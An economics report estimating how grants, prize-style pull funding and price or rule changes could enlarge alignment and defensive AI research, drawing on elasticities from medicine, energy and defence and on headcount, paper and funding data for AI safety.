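# How much funding, prizes and regulation could raise alignment and defensive AI research: the quantitative estimates

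## What does it mean to redirect research, and how is the response measured?

Alignment research is meant to make AI systems reliably pursue the aims people intend, and to check that they do. Defensive AI covers AI tools that mainly help protect against harm, for example by finding and fixing software flaws, and research on those tools. Both compete for people, computers and money with capability research, which expands what AI systems can do. Governments, foundations and companies that want more alignment and defensive work can pay for it, promise to reward it, or change the prices and rules that AI developers face. Economists have spent decades measuring how research responds to such measures in other fields, chiefly energy, medicine and defence. Nobody seems to have published an estimate that applies those measurements to AI safety, so any answer for AI has to rely on figures from other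 fields.

### Elasticity

Alignment research usually grows by a smaller proportion than its funding. Doubling the money would double the research if funders could find twice as many capable people, at the same salaries, with equally good problems to work on, but they usually can't.

Economists describe the size of the response with an elasticity: the percentage change in research that goes with a one percent change in its cause, here funding. If the elasticity e stays constant over the range in question, then

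R1/R0 = (F1/F0)^e

where F0 and F1 are funding before and after the change, and R0 and R1 are the research before and after. With e = 1, doubled funding gives doubled research. With e = 0.5, it gives 2^0.5 = 1.41 times the research, so 100 percent more money yields 41 percent more work. The same formula run backwards is more sobering. A funder who wants to double the research at e = 0.5 must quadruple the money, and at e = 0.25 must multiply it by sixteen.

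Treating e as constant is a simplification. Economists usually observe changes much smaller than a tenfold increase in a small field's budget, and the response to the last dollar of such an increase may differ from the response to the first.

Spending on research can, in principle, double without any increase in the amount of research done. Bloom, Van Reenen and Williams (2019) give a limiting case in *A Toolkit of Policies to Promote Innovation*. If scientists do all the research and their number is fixed, extra government spending raises their wages but produces no additional research. The paper calls this example extreme because people can move into research from other work or from abroad, and higher pay eventually draws more people into training.

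### What the number counts

"Research" in the formula can stand for at least four things: money spent, researcher-years worked (one is a person's full-time research for a year), papers or patents produced, and useful results. These can change by different amounts, as an invented example shows. Suppose spending on a field doubles. Competition for staff raises the cost of a researcher-year by 25 percent, so researcher-years rise by a factor of 2/1.25 = 1.6. The newcomers have less experience, and papers per researcher-year fall by 10 percent. The share of papers that anyone later uses drops from 10 percent to 8 percent.

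| Measure | After ÷ before | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Researcher-years | 1.60 | 0.68 |
| Papers | 1.44 | 0.53 |
| Useful results | 1.15 | 0.20 |

All four elasticities correctly describe the same event, so two economists can report 1.0 and 0.2 for the same programme without disagreeing. A reader who uses the spending elasticity of 1.0 to predict the increase in useful results will overestimate it by a factor of five.

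Each measure also has its own faults. Spending figures are available before the research produces results, but firms have tax reasons to label other spending as research. Bloom and colleagues cite work on China in which companies relabelled a substantial amount of ordinary expenditure as research and development (R&D) after a change in the tax rules. Patent records are public and go back a long way, which is why so many of the estimates use them. However, Dugoua and Moscona (2025), in *The Economics of Climate Innovation*, point out that many patented inventions never reach a market, that firms differ in how readily they patent, that some patents serve only to block rivals, and that much knowledge stays secret or cannot be patented. Scientific papers capture early ideas better than patents do, but miss most of the research companies do privately.

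Even an accurate count of new inventions may mislead, because inventions prompted by a shift in money or demand may be less important, on average, than the ones people would have made anyway. Dugoua and Moscona cite research on wind power, where growing demand seems to have led only to incremental improvements. The same concern applies to alignment, where patents would be a poor guide. A count of papers would miss methods that a company keeps to itself, and would include existing work that had only been renamed to attract funding.

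### Amount and direction

Redirecting research means increasing one kind of research relative to another, so growth in alignment research is not enough by itself. Suppose a field has 100 units of capability research and 5 of alignment research (again, invented numbers). If a general boom raises both by half, there is more alignment research, but the ratio is unchanged and nothing has been redirected. If alignment research doubles to 10 while capability research triples to 300, alignment research has grown, but the balance has shifted toward capability research. If researchers move 5 units of work from capability to alignment, total research stays at 105 and the alignment share doubles, so research has been redirected toward alignment.

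Growth in research on one technology can be mistaken for a shift away from another. Between 1990 and 2010, patents on solar power and batteries climbed steeply, but patents on combustion and fossil fuel supply also grew. Dugoua and Moscona judge that the growth in clean energy innovation largely added to fossil fuel innovation instead of replacing it.

In *Distorted Innovation*, Acemoglu (2023) discusses a study of air conditioners and water heaters in American mail-order catalogues from 1957 to 1993. When energy prices rose, the models on offer became more energy-efficient, but the overall pace of technical change did not rise significantly. Engineers had apparently switched what they were improving. Acemoglu takes this as a sign that prices may affect the direction of research more than its amount.

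Which of the two matters for AI depends on why someone wants the research. If a particular problem, such as building a reliable test for hidden goals in a model, needs a certain quantity of work, the amount done by a given date is what counts. If the danger is a gap between what AI systems can do and what people can verify about them, doubling alignment research may achieve little while capability research triples.

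### How researchers choose between fields

The theory behind redirecting research is called directed technical change. It explains how incentives affect which technologies people invent, as well as how many. In the short version in Acemoglu's lecture, a fixed number of scientists choose between two technologies that can partly substitute for each other, such as clean and dirty energy, or preventive and curative medicine. Scientists earn the profits from what they invent, so each works in the field with the higher expected reward. A larger market raises that reward, and a higher markup over production cost usually does too. Scientists keep switching fields until the expected reward is the same in both.

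As one technology pulls ahead, its product becomes cheaper and the next improvement to it earns less, so scientists return to the neglected field. Path dependence works against this, since past work in a field can make further work there easier. Acemoglu measures path dependence with a parameter δ, between 0 and 1, and uses another, σ, for roughly how easily the economy can swap one technology for the other. If δ × σ is below 1, research settles into a stable mix of both technologies. If it is above 1, an early lead grows and in the long run only one of them advances.

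Path dependence also increases the response to incentives. In the stable case, a one percent rise in the relative size of a technology's market shifts the ratio of the two technologies by (σ − 1)/(1 − δσ) percent. If σ is 2, the shift is 1 percent without path dependence (δ = 0) and 2 percent when δ = 0.25.

In the stable case, a burst of funding mostly can't change the direction of research for long. The knowledge remains, but once the money stops, the mix of research drifts back to where the ordinary rewards put it. Dugoua and Moscona describe an earlier model of clean and dirty energy with stronger path dependence, in which a temporary subsidy can be enough, because once clean technology has overtaken dirty technology, researchers prefer it without the subsidy. Acemoglu's re-estimates for automation, medical research and cars fall in the stable case, which is some reason to favour lasting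 incentives over a single large push, if AI resembles those fields.

The sign of the response can change with σ. When σ is above 1, research follows the bigger market, and when it is below 1, scarcity draws research to whatever has fallen behind. After the Dust Bowl ruined soils in the American Midwest in the 1930s, plant breeders turned towards the crops that had suffered most, which Acemoglu interprets as an example of the scarcity effect. If customers will not give important work to a powerful AI system without good evidence that it behaves well, each advance in capability raises the reward for alignment research, and the market redirects some research by itself. It redirects much less if customers treat such evidence as optional. Defensive AI looks closer to the Dust Bowl case, since better tools for attackers make defences more valuable, though someone still has to be willing to pay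 for them.

Profit is also only part of why people choose alignment work. Researchers care about reputation, and Acemoglu notes that a research community may value some breakthroughs more than others, such as matching human performance in AI. Some people choose alignment because they think it is important, and will do it for less pay. Still, the main economic argument for intervening is that developers have little financial reason to consider harms that fall on others, so the market reward for preventing those harms tends to be too low.

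### Short run and long run

An elasticity needs a stated time period. Laboratories take time to hire, and people take time to learn a field, so the response in the first year is usually a fraction of the eventual one.

Bloom, Griffith and Van Reenen (2000), in *Do R&D Tax Credits Work?*, estimated both from a single set of data. They followed nine rich countries from 1979 to 1997 and compared the R&D that businesses paid for with its cost after tax, which governments kept changing. Because the cause here is a cost, the elasticity is negative: cheaper research means more research. They found an elasticity of about −0.14 within the year. They also found that R&D is very persistent, with about 0.87 of any change carrying over into the following year. The long-run elasticity follows from adding up the carried-over effects:

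long-run elasticity = short-run elasticity / (1 − carry-over) = −0.144 / (1 − 0.868) ≈ −1.09

So a 10 percent fall in cost raises R&D by a little over 1 percent at first and by roughly 10 percent in the long run. On these figures, the elasticity reaches about −0.27 in the second year and −0.55 in the fifth, and does not pass −0.8 until the tenth. For alignment research over the next two years, the appropriate elasticity is therefore about a quarter of the long-run one.

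The long-run figure is less certain than the first-year one because it depends heavily on the carry-over. Changing the carry-over by one standard error (0.043) in either direction, with the first-year effect held fixed, gives long-run elasticities from −0.82 to −1.62. When Bloom and colleagues used the accumulated stock of R&D instead of yearly spending, they estimated a long-run elasticity of about −3.4, though they trusted the yearly figures more. They also found signs that some of the response was companies moving R&D between countries, which raises R&D in the country with the tax credit without adding to the world total.

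### Three levers

One way to increase a kind of research is to fund it directly, through grants, contracts or public laboratories. Another is to promise a reward for results. The University of Chicago's *Market Shaping Resources* calls the first "push" funding, which pays for inputs, and the second "pull" funding, which pays for outputs and outcomes. Pull funding includes prizes and advance market commitments, in which a funder promises, before a product exists, to buy it or top up its price once it meets a standard. For example, a health ministry might promise to buy any AI tool that can repair flaws in hospital software to a stated level of reliability, and pay nothing until one does. The third way is to change prices or rules. A carbon tax makes polluting engines more expensive to run, which makes research on clean ones more attractive. For AI, the equivalents would be liability for harm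 or a test that a system must pass before release.

Tax credits count as a price measure because they lower the price of research itself, but they are an imprecise way to redirect it. In their policy toolkit, Bloom and colleagues note that governments can aim grants at the research with the widest benefits but find it hard to aim tax breaks that way.

Elasticities for different levers can't be compared directly, because each measures the response to a one percent change in a different quantity. Suppose research has an elasticity of 0.5 to both grant funding and market size, so that a 10 percent increase in either raises research by 5 percent. Increasing a $100 million grant budget by 10 percent costs $10 million, while increasing a $10 billion market by 10 percent requires somebody to spend another $1 billion.

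Most of the measurements come from energy, medicine and defence, because funding, prices or demand in those fields sometimes change for reasons unrelated to the promise of the research. Funders try to back the best people and the most promising problems, which might have flourished without them, so simply comparing funded with unfunded work overstates the effect of funding. Fuel prices, however, jump because of events far from any laboratory, and patent offices classify inventions finely enough to show what engineers did next. Popp (2002), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, could therefore show that higher energy prices led to more energy-saving inventions, and that the quality of existing knowledge mattered so much that leaving it out made the estimates worse. In medicine, ageing populations change the number of patients for a given drug, and economists can compare scientists who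 narrowly won a large grant with those who narrowly missed one. Military research budgets rise and fall with politics. AI has had few such independent changes. Money, talent and public interest all grew during the same years in which the systems improved, so it is very hard to say how much of the growth in alignment research any one of them caused.

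## How large are alignment and defensive AI research, and how fast do they already grow?

Converting an elasticity into a number of researchers or papers also requires the field's current size and its baseline growth, meaning the growth expected without any new intervention. Rough estimates of both exist for alignment research, but they differ widely. The number of dedicated staff appears to grow by about 21 percent a year, while the number of safety papers at the main conferences roughly doubled each year between 2019 and 2025. For defensive AI, only fragmentary data exist.

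### People

The most detailed headcount of AI safety staff dates from September 2025. Its compiler used an AI search tool to find organisations, then estimated their full-time staff from their websites. The technical list has about 620 people at 68 active organisations, including 50 at the British government's AI Security Institute, 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, and ten or fewer at each of many university groups. A separate list has 489 people at 45 policy, governance and advocacy organisations, but most of these people don't do alignment research.

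The number of technical staff has grown by 21 percent a year since 2010, based on an exponential fit, which is enough to double the field in about 3.6 years. The number of organisations grew slightly faster, at 24 percent a year. The same compiler's 2022 model predicted 484 technical staff for 2025, and the 2025 count was 28 percent higher. Some of that gap may reflect a more thorough search in 2025 rather than extra hiring.

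The 21 percent is probably too low. The list gives one staff figure for each organisation and the years it opened and closed. If the compiler applied that figure to every year, a laboratory that grew from five people to forty would count as forty from the start, and the 21 percent would omit its growth. The compiler's separate estimates of about 300 technical staff in 2022 and 620 in 2025 imply growth of 27 percent a year.

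The estimate of the field's size is also uncertain. One organisation, Apart Research, is listed twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40. A critic who works on technical safety at a university raised the larger objection that the list only covers people at organisations that describe themselves as working on AI safety, while a lot of the work happens elsewhere. The critic suggested looking at Chinese research institutes and at "responsible AI" centres in American universities. Some staff at the listed organisations do other work, which inflates the count, but the critic expected the omissions to be larger. The compiler agreed that the list measures employment at safety organisations and is only a proxy for the size of the field.

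How many people it leaves out depends on what counts as relevant work. An older essay, *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020), sets out the arithmetic. It starts from the number of academics working on AI, which it put at 84,000 to 103,000, and multiplies by the share of their work that helps with aligning very advanced systems:

relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

Suppose, using invented figures, that 80 percent of AI work is on capabilities and a tenth of that work also makes present systems safer. Another 5 percent of AI work aims directly at making present systems safer, and 10 percent of all this safety work carries over to advanced systems. The relevant share is then 1.3 percent, or about 1,200 people out of 90,000. The essay discounts their work by 80 percent compared with work aimed at the alignment problem itself, which leaves the equivalent of about 230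 full-time alignment researchers. If only 1 percent of the safety work carries over, the equivalent is about 23.

The essay concluded from its own guesses that academics were contributing on the same scale as the dedicated field. Critics thought the discount was far too small. One guessed that the dedicated field had done about 70 percent of the work by value, and argued that people working on other problems will seldom help with the hardest parts of alignment. When this exchange took place in 2020, few academics wrote about the safety of large language models, but many more do now.

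### Papers

In July 2026 researchers published a classification of all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A language model assigned each paper, based on its title and abstract, to one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explanation; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It put 2,328 papers, 4.2 percent of the total, under AI safety.

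| Year | AI safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (before NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

Between 2022 and 2025 the number of safety papers rose about 2.5-fold a year on average. Part of this growth came from conferences accepting more papers of all kinds. Total accepted papers grew by 35 percent a year and the safety share by 85 percent a year (1.35 × 1.85 ≈ 2.5). The safety share rose fastest in 2024, when it nearly tripled. It then rose by 46 percent in 2025 and 37 percent in 2026, so the 2022–2025 average would make a poor forecast.

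Safety papers became a larger share of the papers at these conferences, which is the shift that matters for redirection. The number of papers outside the safety class also grew, from 4,950 in 2022 to 11,505 in 2025.

The safety class is broad. It includes 657 papers on interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, 584 on attacks on models and resistance to them, and 457 on training models to behave as intended. Only 34 are about scheming and deception, and 9 about control, which means keeping an AI system from doing harm even if it has bad aims. The 8.3 percent is therefore less reassuring for a funder worried about models that hide their intentions than for one worried about users talking a chatbot out of its safeguards. Conference figures also leave out workshop papers, preprints and blog posts, where much safety research appears.

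The group also searched the papers' full texts for ties to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. It found ties in 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019 and in 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 with retrievable text. The number of papers without a tie rose from 4 to 804, which accounts for about 85 percent of the increase. The group estimates that the search misses around a tenth of the ties to organisations, which would hardly change the result.

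### Why the two growth rates differ

The headcount grows 21 percent a year while the number of papers doubles, and much of the difference comes from researchers who aren't included in the headcount. For example, a university researcher who switches from making models faster to making them harder to attack adds to the paper count but usually not to the headcount.

They can't explain the whole gap, because papers with a tie to a tracked organisation or funder still grew three times as fast as staff, from 5 to 150 in seven years, or 63 percent a year. Some of the remaining gap comes from definitions, since a professor with a grant from a safety funder has a tie in the paper data but may not appear in the staff list. The periods also differ. The staff curve starts in 2010 and averages ten slow years with five fast ones, while the paper series begins just before the fast years. With only 5 papers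 at the start, a handful more or fewer would also change the growth rate considerably.

Changes in researchers' vocabulary may also inflate the paper count, even though the model applied the same instructions to every year. A 2019 abstract about misleading an image classifier might not have mentioned safety, while a 2026 abstract about misleading a chatbot very likely does. Nobody can tell from titles and abstracts how much of the growth comes from new wording rather than new work.

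A baseline growth rate of 20 to 30 percent a year seems reasonable for funding that pays the salaries of dedicated researchers. For the wider literature, the recent growth in its share of conference papers, around 40 percent a year, is a better guide than the much faster growth before it. The number of papers grows faster than the share because the conferences are growing too.

### Funding by source

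Foundations and individual donors provide most of the spending on record. *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest for people who seek or give grants, lists what eleven funders gave in 2025 and expect to give in 2026. These amounts add up to about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, dominates both totals. The foundation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The *AI safety funder bulletin* gives $400 million for 2025 because it adds up public grants from two of the foundation's funds, which cover a slightly different range of work.

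Funders can commit money well before researchers spend it. In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, as much as in all of 2025. The foundation has often made grants that last several years, so some of this money will pay for work in 2027 and later.

Several of the 2026 figures are guesses. The compilers estimated $350 million for Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, by doubling its giving in the first six months. They estimated $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation, which had announced $130 million of grants and a plan to give $1 billion across all its causes. The foundation's AI resilience programme also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. The 2026 total falls to about $1.5 billion if one replaces these two estimates with what each funder had already given and uses the low end of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's announced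 range.

Some money also passes through two funders and is counted twice. Removing the three most obvious regranters (Lightcone Commons, Manifund and BlueDot Impact) lowers the 2026 total by only $30 million. Longview is a bigger double-counting risk, since it mostly recommends grants that other donors then make. Grants that funders keep private have the opposite effect, because the total leaves them out.

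Company safety teams are the largest gap. The 2025 headcount includes 90 technical safety staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta. A 2023 estimate put the full cost of a safety researcher at the large developers at $400,000 to $600,000 a year, so 90 would cost $36 million to $54 million. That leaves out most of the computing, and 90 looks low. Anthropic alone had 5,300 employees by November 2026 (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*), and the 2025 headcount gives it 40 safety staff. If the four companies had ten times as many safety researchers as listed, they would have spent about as much as all the foundations did in 2025.

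Governments add at least tens of millions of dollars. The AI Security Institute's 50 technical staff would cost $20 million a year at $400,000 each, not counting any outside grants. The US National Science Foundation ran a $20 million programme on safe AI across 2023 and 2024, but $5 million of that came from Open Philanthropy, so adding government and foundation totals would count that $5 million twice.

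| Source | 2025 | 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundations and donors | $0.5–0.55 billion | $1.5–1.8 billion | Includes multi-year commitments and guesses |
| Company safety teams | $0.04–0.5 billion | Not estimated | Uncertain staff numbers; computing mostly left out |
| Governments | At least $0.02 billion | Not estimated | Covers one institute's staff only |

Together these rows come to between $0.6 billion and $1.1 billion for 2025, and at least $1.5 billion for 2026.

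Funding has grown faster than staff. The main foundations gave about $115 million to AI safety in 2022, so their giving rose 4.8-fold by 2025, while technical staff rose 2.07-fold. Dividing the logarithms, ln 2.07 / ln 4.8, gives 0.46. This ratio can't be read as the elasticity of research to funding, because good researchers also attract money and the funder lists for the two years differ. *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026), a dataset of 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, also suggests that money and research attention rarely move together, and that one tends to follow the other by years.

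### The expected inflow from AI wealth

Much larger sums may be coming. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, projected in September 2026 that AI wealth would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. His figure covers all causes, and he assumed that both Anthropic and OpenAI would list their shares. Pollard cites a similar estimate of at least $37 billion a year from Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. The agreement between the two estimates may be weak evidence, since both depend on the valuations of the same few companies.

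Anthropic priced its first public shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) traces three pools of stock intended for charity. The company put 5 percent of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, worth about $74 billion on 23 November. Employees had pledged about $23 billion in shares, which the company would match with roughly $53 billion more, both valued at $95 a share. The seven founders have promised 80 percent of their holdings, worth $112 billion at the offer price. The first two pools were worth $144 billion on 23 November, $12 billion less than four days earlier, because the share price had fallen.

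Very little of this can pay for research yet. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The founders may have to wait up to a year, and the company's filing describes their pledges as voluntary and revocable. Anthropic has not announced a timetable for the Public Benefit Fund. Employees can place shares in donor-advised funds, which give them an immediate tax deduction but have no deadline for passing the money on.

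It is also unclear how much will go to AI safety. Anthropic's own recent commitments include $200 million for work on the effects of AI on jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that places people in nonprofits, and $50 million for charities around San Francisco. *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 30 November 2026) announced that Coefficient Giving and its main donors' foundation would put $3.5 billion into global health, including $2 billion for malaria, partly because they expect other donors to give much more in the coming years.

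How much extra money AI safety gets depends largely on donors' choices. If donors give $40 billion a year and 2 percent goes to AI safety, the field gets an extra $0.8 billion a year. If the share is instead 12 percent, about what Open Philanthropy had spent on AI safety up to 2023, the field gets $4.8 billion a year, more than twice the expected 2026 total from foundations. Both figures are rough and assume that donors pay out as fast as Berger projected.

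The inflow also depends on AI share prices staying high. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely the leading developers are to lose around 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter on a draft quoted an AI model's estimate of 10 percent and would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that several of the largest existing funders are also heavily exposed to AI, so a crash could reduce existing and new funding together. Another comment was that a crash may matter less than it seems, because safety funding would be less urgent if AI progress had stalled.

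### Compared with spending on AI

AIAIAI.FYI's *AI investment ticker* adds private investment in AI companies worldwide to the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. In 2025, private investment was $211 billion and capital spending was $376 billion, for a total of $587 billion. If the third quarter's pace continues through December, the 2026 figures would be about $590 billion and $699 billion, for a total of roughly $1.29 trillion.

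Foundations gave about $1 to AI safety for every $1,100 of AI investment in 2025, and $1 for every $700 to $900 in 2026. The ratio of safety giving to AI investment rose because giving roughly tripled while investment a little more than doubled.

These ratios don't show how alignment research compares with capability research, because most of the capital spending buys data centres, which mainly serve customers, and the companies' filings don't separate AI from other computing. The total also counts some money twice, since AI developers spend part of their private investment on renting computers from the same four companies. The ratio in the conference papers is very different, at about one safety paper to eleven others in 2026, partly because a paper costs far less than a data centre and partly because companies don't publish much of their capability research. Measuring whether alignment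 is keeping up would require the developers' research budgets, split by purpose.

### Defensive AI

The data on defensive AI research cover only parts of the field, so they don't give its total size. The 2025 headcount includes five AI security organisations, with 21 technical staff in total. Of the conference papers on safety, 783, or about a third, concern adversarial robustness, red-teaming (staging attacks on a model to find its weaknesses) or safeguards. Interpretability overtook robustness as the largest topic in 2023, so robustness research has probably grown more slowly than safety research as a whole.

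Nearly all of this work protects AI models from people. Neither source includes much research on using AI for public defense, such as finding flaws in hospital software or spotting an outbreak early. Only 3 of the 2,328 safety papers are about biological risk. The classification also did not cover security conferences, where researchers who build tools for finding software flaws tend to publish.

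Biosecurity has the clearest funding trend. Coefficient Giving made $30 million of biosecurity grants in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in the first part of 2026, so the total has more than doubled each year. But biosecurity includes protective equipment, vaccines and disease surveillance, and much of that involves no AI. The $150 million therefore overstates defensive AI funding, though it includes some of the work that defensive funders most want.

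AIAIAI.FYI has a category for private AI investment in defence and security, but it is too broad to be a baseline for cybersecurity because it presumably includes military drone makers. Government cybersecurity research budgets would be a better baseline for a public programme, but someone would first have to separate spending on AI tools from cryptography, secure hardware and everything else.

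## How much more research does public funding produce?

Public funding increases research, but less than proportionally. In medicine, 10 percent more grant money leads to about 4 percent more private patents in the research areas that receive it. In defence, 10 percent more government research money leads companies to spend 5 to 6 percent more of their own money on research. The two figures measure different things, and the margin of error on the medical one extends down to zero. Studies of grants to small firms can't be used to calculate a similar percentage, but they show that some kinds of funding worked much better than others.

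### Patents from medical grants

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the world's largest funder of medical research. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) estimates how many extra patents NIH grants lead to at drug and biotechnology companies. Its data cover 153,076 grants from 1980 to 2005 and life-science patents up to 2012.

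The luck comes from how the NIH ranks applications. Committees of scientists, each responsible for one branch of science such as cell signalling, score applications and rank them against each other. Each NIH institute, responsible for a disease area such as cancer, then funds its applications in order of committee rank until the money runs out. Because the ranks are relative, two branches of cancer research with equally good applications near the cut-off can end up with different numbers of grants.

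Azoulay and colleagues looked at the 25 applications on either side of each cut-off and calculated how much funding each research area would have received if half of its applications in that window had won. An area's windfall is the difference between what it actually received and this amount. An area's windfall in one year did not predict its windfall in the year before or after, and it was unrelated to the funding the area received outside the window. Both results are what we would expect if the windfalls were due to luck.

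An extra $10 million for a research area led to 2.7 more private patents in that area. In an average year, an area received $40.6 million and had 24.8 related private patents, so the result converts to an elasticity as follows:

elasticity = extra patents per $10 million × average funding in units of $10 million / average patents = 2.668 × 4.06 / 24.8 ≈ 0.44

An area has about 6.1 patents for every $10 million of NIH money, and the next $10 million adds 2.7, or 44 percent of the average. The average counts all 24.8 patents, many of which companies would have made without any NIH grants, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that NIH money has steeply diminishing returns.

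The standard error is 1.37 patents, so the 95 percent range runs from roughly zero to 5.3 patents, or from 0 to 0.88 as an elasticity. A simpler method uses all changes in an area's funding instead of isolating the windfalls, and allows for trends in each disease and each branch of science. It gives 3.2 patents per $10 million and an elasticity of 0.53, with a 95 percent range of about 0.41 to 0.65. This estimate is more precise, but it may be too high, because the NIH may have given more money to areas that were about to produce more patents anyway.

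The main estimate also changed between versions of the study. Azoulay and colleagues reported 2.3 patents in the abstract of their 2015 working paper, while NBER's summary of the same paper, *NIH Funding Spurs Private Patenting* (2015), gave 3.1. At the averages in the published version, these figures imply elasticities of 0.38 and 0.51. The differences are small compared with the statistical margin of error, but they are a reason not to rely much on the second decimal place.

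The 24.8 patents include private patents on similar subjects whether or not they cite NIH-funded work, so they can help show whether public funding crowds out private research. If NIH grants had only replaced research that companies were going to do anyway, the total would not have risen. It rose by 2.7, slightly more than the increase of 2.3 in patents citing NIH-funded research. Companies may still have cut some of their own research. Azoulay and colleagues point out that total patenting can rise while private investment falls, for instance if researchers trained on NIH grants take jobs in industry and make the remaining work more productive.

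Half of the extra patents were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant for. This is a benefit in medicine, and earlier studies that looked only within a disease missed it. In AI, a similar spillover could be harmful, because some findings about how models work also help developers make models more capable. Any extra work on capabilities would not shift research toward alignment.

The 0.44 response is also slow. Only about 20 percent of the grants awarded between 1980 and 1985 had contributed to a patent within ten years, although the share was approaching 40 percent for grants from the early 1990s. Even after twenty years, fewer than 5 percent of grants had produced research cited by a patent on an approved drug. AI research reaches products much faster than drug research, so its lags should be shorter.

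The estimate may be too low for a lasting programme because it is based on windfalls. A windfall arrives after scientists have designed their projects and applied, so it pays for work that was ready to start. The method therefore can't measure how many people would enter a field if they expected its funding to stay high. How many suitable people there are and how far their pay would rise are separate questions.

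### Private spending in defence

When governments spend more on research, companies' own research spending can rise or fall. A government contract might give a company knowledge and equipment that make its own projects more worthwhile, or it might pay for research the company had already budgeted for. Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War*, tested this with data on industries in the mostly rich countries of the OECD and on firms in France.

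Moretti and colleagues used changes in defence research spending that they could predict without knowing how an industry's prospects were changing, so that they would not credit the funding with growth that would have happened anyway. Many military budgets, for instance, rose sharply after 2001. They found that a 10 percent increase in government-funded research raised privately funded research by 5 to 6 percent. The first draft had a lower figure of 4.3 percent, as reported by ITIF (2019), an American technology policy institute. All of these figures point to crowding in.

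The resulting elasticity of 0.5 to 0.6 describes only the companies' own money. Total spending includes the government's increase as well, and its elasticity depends on g, the government's share of the total before the increase:

total elasticity = g + (1 − g) × private elasticity

When public funding rises by 1 percent, total research spending in an industry rises by 0.60 to 0.68 percent if the government pays for 20 percent of the research, by 0.75 to 0.80 percent if it pays for half, and by at least 0.90 percent if it pays for 80 percent. Much of this increase is the public money itself. If companies didn't change their own spending, total spending would still rise by 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 percent. Foundations supply about half or more of the recorded spending on AI safety, so total spending would follow their budgets fairly closely whatever companies did.

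The number of private dollars that each public dollar attracts also depends on who was paying beforehand. It equals the private elasticity multiplied by the ratio of private to public spending:

| Private spending for each public dollar, before the increase | Extra private spending per extra public dollar |
|---|---|
| $4.00 | $2.00–2.40 |
| $1.00 | $0.50–0.60 |
| $0.25 | $0.13–0.15 |

These figures are calculated from the published elasticity and invented spending ratios. The bottom row may be closer to a young field in which outside money dominates, though a funder who reads that defence research "crowds in" private money might expect a result like the top row.

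*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) draws on earlier work by Belenzon and Cioaca, who found that military research contracts attract private investment because firms hope to win later purchases without having to compete for them. The expectation of later sales may therefore explain part of the response that Moretti and colleagues measured. Most research grants, including a foundation grant for alignment research, offer no such prospect. A health ministry that funded AI tools for repairing hospital software, and was known to buy the ones that worked, would be much closer to the defence case.

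The US research contracts of the Second World War, which Gross and Sampat have studied, are even harder to turn into an elasticity. Government research money grew from a small base while military orders, conscription and secrecy also changed what firms and universities could do. The percentage response to the money alone would be hard to separate from the war's other effects.

### Grants to small firms

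Since 1982, American government agencies have given research grants to small firms through the Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) programme, which spent $3.11 billion in 2018. A firm applies for a small Phase 1 award to show that an idea could work. Phase 1 winners can then apply for a larger Phase 2 award to develop and demonstrate it. Officials rank the applicants in each competition, so economists can compare firms just above the cut-off with those just below it.

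Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, compared winning and losing applicants for Department of Energy grants. A Phase 1 grant of $150,000 roughly doubled a firm's chance of later receiving venture capital, from about 10 to 19 percent, and most of the effect appeared within two years. Winners also later had more patents and revenue. Howell considers it unlikely that the effect came from investors treating the award as a seal of approval. There was no sign that winners harmed the applicants they had narrowly beaten. The comparison can't show whether the grants increased venture funding for energy as a whole.

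Phase 2 grants, worth up to about $1 million, had no measurable effect apart from a small increase in patents weighted by citations, according to Howell's summary in NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*. Almost 40 percent of Phase 1 winners did not apply for Phase 2. Howell found signs of adverse selection, meaning that the firms that did apply tended not to be the ones with the best prospects.

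The Air Force usually offered SBIR grants for something very specific, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft, and some firms had come to rely on winning one award after another. In 2018 it added open competitions, in which firms could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need. It kept the specific competitions and used the same review process for both.

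Howell and colleagues compared winners and losers in both kinds of competition, using 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award. They followed the firms until January 2023. The effects below are in percentage points.

| Outcome for the firm | Effect of winning a specific award | Effect of winning an open award | Difference (standard error) | Average among applicants |
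|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence contract outside SBIR | −8.6 | +11.4 | 20.0 (9.6) | 16.6% |
| Venture capital | −0.6 | +11.8 | 12.4 (6.0) | 9.2% |
| Patent | −8.7 | +8.9 | 17.6 (6.9) | 11.2% |
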